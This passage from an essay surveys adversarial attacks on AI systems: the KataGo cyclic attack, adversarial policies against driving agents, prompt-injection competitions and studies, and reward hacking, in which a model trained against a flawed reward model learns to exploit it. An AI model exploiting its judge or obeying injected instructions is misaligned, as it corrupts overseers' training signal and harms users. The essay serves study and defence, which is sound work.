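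Gleave gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also earns 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the flaw doesn't reward crashing.

Gleave also accepts that more capable systems are often more robust. In 2023 he guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. He counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He did not calculate these figures from the Go results.

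### Objections to the argument

The failure of three kinds of defence makes it less likely that the results only show what happens when nobody has tried to make a system secure. That was a good objection to the original attack, because KataGo's developers built it to win ordinary games, not to withstand attacks. The defences were still small projects, though, compared with what a company might spend on protecting a valuable product.

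The attacker also had a frozen copy of KataGo and played it about a million times. Few attackers could do that with a private system, although people later used the resulting attack without such access. Other systems may take far fewer attempts to exploit. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as an email or a hotel review. Its automated attacker got past many defences in a small number of attempts, even though it could see only whether each attempt had succeeded.

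A person who lost to the cyclic attack would probably work out why and avoid it next time. A frozen program can't learn from a loss, and every copy of it has the same weakness, so an attacker can use one discovery against all of them. Updating the program during an attack, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, might help a great deal, but an attacker could then try to influence what it learns.

Rare failures don't matter to many users. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, for example, may never see a vulnerable ring. But a system can also fail because of small problems that nobody caused on purpose. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models office and software tasks, then changed one thing the model relied on, such as by leaving out a detail, adding something irrelevant or including an error. Each task remained possible. The average score fell from 70.3 to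 55.0 on one set of tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on the first set, 88, but scored only 47 after the changes. These results show that a model can score well under clean conditions and still be unreliable. They don't show how often rare failures matter, because the disturbances were much more ordinary than the cyclic attack.

Go may also be unusual in how long its fights can last, which helps the cyclic attack work even against deep search. A system whose mistakes have immediate consequences might catch them more easily, as KataGo did with the gift attack. This is a good reason not to apply KataGo's exact win rates to other systems, but other networks could still confidently misjudge unusual situations.

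### When is the threat real?

An attack like the one on KataGo is most worrying under four conditions:

- The system's policy stays fixed long enough for someone to find and use a weakness.
- The attacker can practise against the system, a copy or something similar.
- The attacker can influence what the system encounters without breaking into it.
- The attacker has something to gain.

Driving, trading and automated cyber defence could all meet these conditions, but to different degrees.

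| | Driving | Trading | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Between software updates | Until the firm changes its program | Between updates |
| Practice | On a similar car or in a simulator | Difficult if the program is private | On a purchased copy, if the product is on sale |
| Influence | Driving nearby | Placing orders | Sending network traffic |
| Possible gain | Damage to a competitor | Trading profit | Stolen data or a ransom |
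| Evidence | Attacks in a simulator | Conjecture | Conjecture |

Peng and colleagues, who also attacked the small StarCraft teams, used the same approach against a self-driving agent in a simulator. They trained a bystander vehicle to make the agent fail. The agent's success rate fell by 80 percentage points on a highway and 40 at an intersection.

Some of this may have been simple obstruction. In a separate comparison, vehicles trained with an older reward formula lowered the success rate by 25 points on the highway and 30 at the intersection, while those trained with the new formula lowered it by 90 and 45. The large difference on the highway suggests that the attacker trained with the new formula had learned something more specific than getting in the way, but the intersection result is less clear.

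Peng and colleagues imagine a company causing crashes among a competitor's cars. A real attacker would have to do this on public roads, with a high risk of injury and of getting caught. The simulator results also don't show that the attack would work on a commercial car.

An attacker could profit more directly from a trading program. If the program always responds to a certain pattern of orders by buying, someone could place those orders and then sell to the program at a higher price. But the attacker would have to find the pattern among the actions of many other traders, and the orders cost money and may be illegal. Gleave and colleagues mentioned trading as an example in their humanoid paper but did not test it.

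Adversarial policies are a plausible threat to cyber-defence products because a criminal can buy one and practise against it privately before attacking its other customers. Peng and colleagues list cyber security as a possible target, but their experiments covered only games and driving.

AI agents that read emails and web pages fit the four conditions better than any of these. Many people can use the same model, and an attacker may only need to send a message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rates probably overstate the risk from a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for,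 while real attackers often wouldn't.

### When the victim is a judge

Gleave is most concerned about AI systems that help train other AI systems. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. The language model learns to produce answers that score well.

A language model trained against a fixed reward model is in much the same position as an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training will favour them, even when nobody intends an attack. Researchers call this reward hacking.

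In an invented example, a judge gives good answers 8 points, most bad answers 3, and one strange kind of bad answer 10. The language model starts by giving good answers half the time and the strange answer once in 10,000 times. In a test on these original answers, the judge would be 99.99% accurate. But because the strange answer scores highest, training the model to earn higher scores can make it give that answer almost every time.

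Developers often try to prevent this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The model then maximises

average score − β × distance from the original model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a model that now gives only one kind of answer, it equals the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ (how often the original model gave that kind of answer). That is about 0.7 for always giving good answers and 9.2 for always giving the strange one.

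| Strength of penalty | Always a good answer | Always the strange answer |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

Good answers are more rewarding than the exploit only under the stronger penalty. But a strong penalty also limits useful changes to the model, which is a problem if developers want it to become much better than the original.

A model also has to find a judge's weakness before it can learn to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. As a check, they built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around the final result. A model primed to leave out the box began exploiting this weakness at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. An unprimed model left out the box only five times in 76,800 answers and never learned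 the exploit. This resembles the Go attacks, where the adversary made little progress until it stumbled on something that worked. The researchers didn't penalise models for moving away from the original model, so their experiments don't show how well that protection works.

Developers can also keep correcting the judge. In the discussion below *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one commenter argued that with these corrections, reward hacking mostly increases the amount of human feedback needed. When the model finds an exploit, people mark down the bad answers and the judge learns from the correction. The judge only has to be accurate about the answers the current model gives. Training could still succeed with a less robust judge, but it would need more feedback.

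Gleave partly agreed, but replied that the amount of feedback could become impractical if people had to correct nearly every exploit separately, as seems to have happened with variations on the cyclic attack. A model might also learn to fool both the people and the judge. The commenter's argument seems right for tasks where people can easily recognise a bad answer. It is less reassuring for tasks that are too hard for people to check, which is where developers would most like to rely on an AI judge.

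Gleave suggests returning the model to an earlier version whenever the judge improves, then training it again. This would remove any bad behavior the model had learned from the old judge, and the judge would only have to resist exploits that had worked before. The method would take more computation, and Gleave offers it as an idea to test. He also considers judges that only inspect a finished model less risky than judges that supply its rewards, because training doesn't directly reward the model for fooling them.

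### Are larger language models more robust?

Larger and more capable language models are often, but not always, harder to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models trained to classify text. An attack on models that classified film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest, which had 7.6 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On a spam-detection task, however, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

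Adversarial training helped models of every size tested. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. But when the defender doubled the computation used for this training, the attacker could keep the same low success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues, defence might eventually need less computation than attack.

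As in Go, training against one attack did not always protect against others. Howe and colleagues trained the models against text added to the end of a message. The larger models also resisted text inserted slightly earlier, but none reliably resisted text at the beginning.

More recent comparisons also find only a weak relationship between capability and robustness. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly more robust on average, but this could easily have been due to chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that prompt injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A small model may sometimes appear safer because it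 can't carry out the attacker's instructions.

These results support the modest conclusion from Go. However, developers have trained many language models specifically to resist attacks, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of capability from that of this training.

### What testers can borrow from Go

An average score is a poor way to find rare failures. If one input in 100,000 makes a system fail, a test with 10,000 random inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. An attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly.

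Like the Go researchers, testers can train an attacker against a fixed copy of the system. It can help to start with a weaker version, as the researchers did, and to let the attacker adapt after each repair.

Fixed tests can make a defence look much better than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ma and colleagues found that one filter stopped every attack in a fixed test but let through 28% of adapted attacks.

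Testers should also report how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ten-attempt test counts a model that fails on the first attempt the same as one that fails on the tenth. The paper therefore measures the computation an attack needs to succeed half the time. In one family of models, increasing the size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised this figure 20-fold for a computation-heavy attack, but less than threefold for a simple one based on ready-made templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model taking about 14 times as much computation to run. Reporting the number of attempts as well would show more clearly how much harder the larger model is to fool.

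A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure, so it also makes sense to limit the damage the system can do if it is fooled. Ma and colleagues examined five defences that had stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed test of one agent. Only Progent, which restricts the actions the agent may take, remained effective when the attacks adapted.
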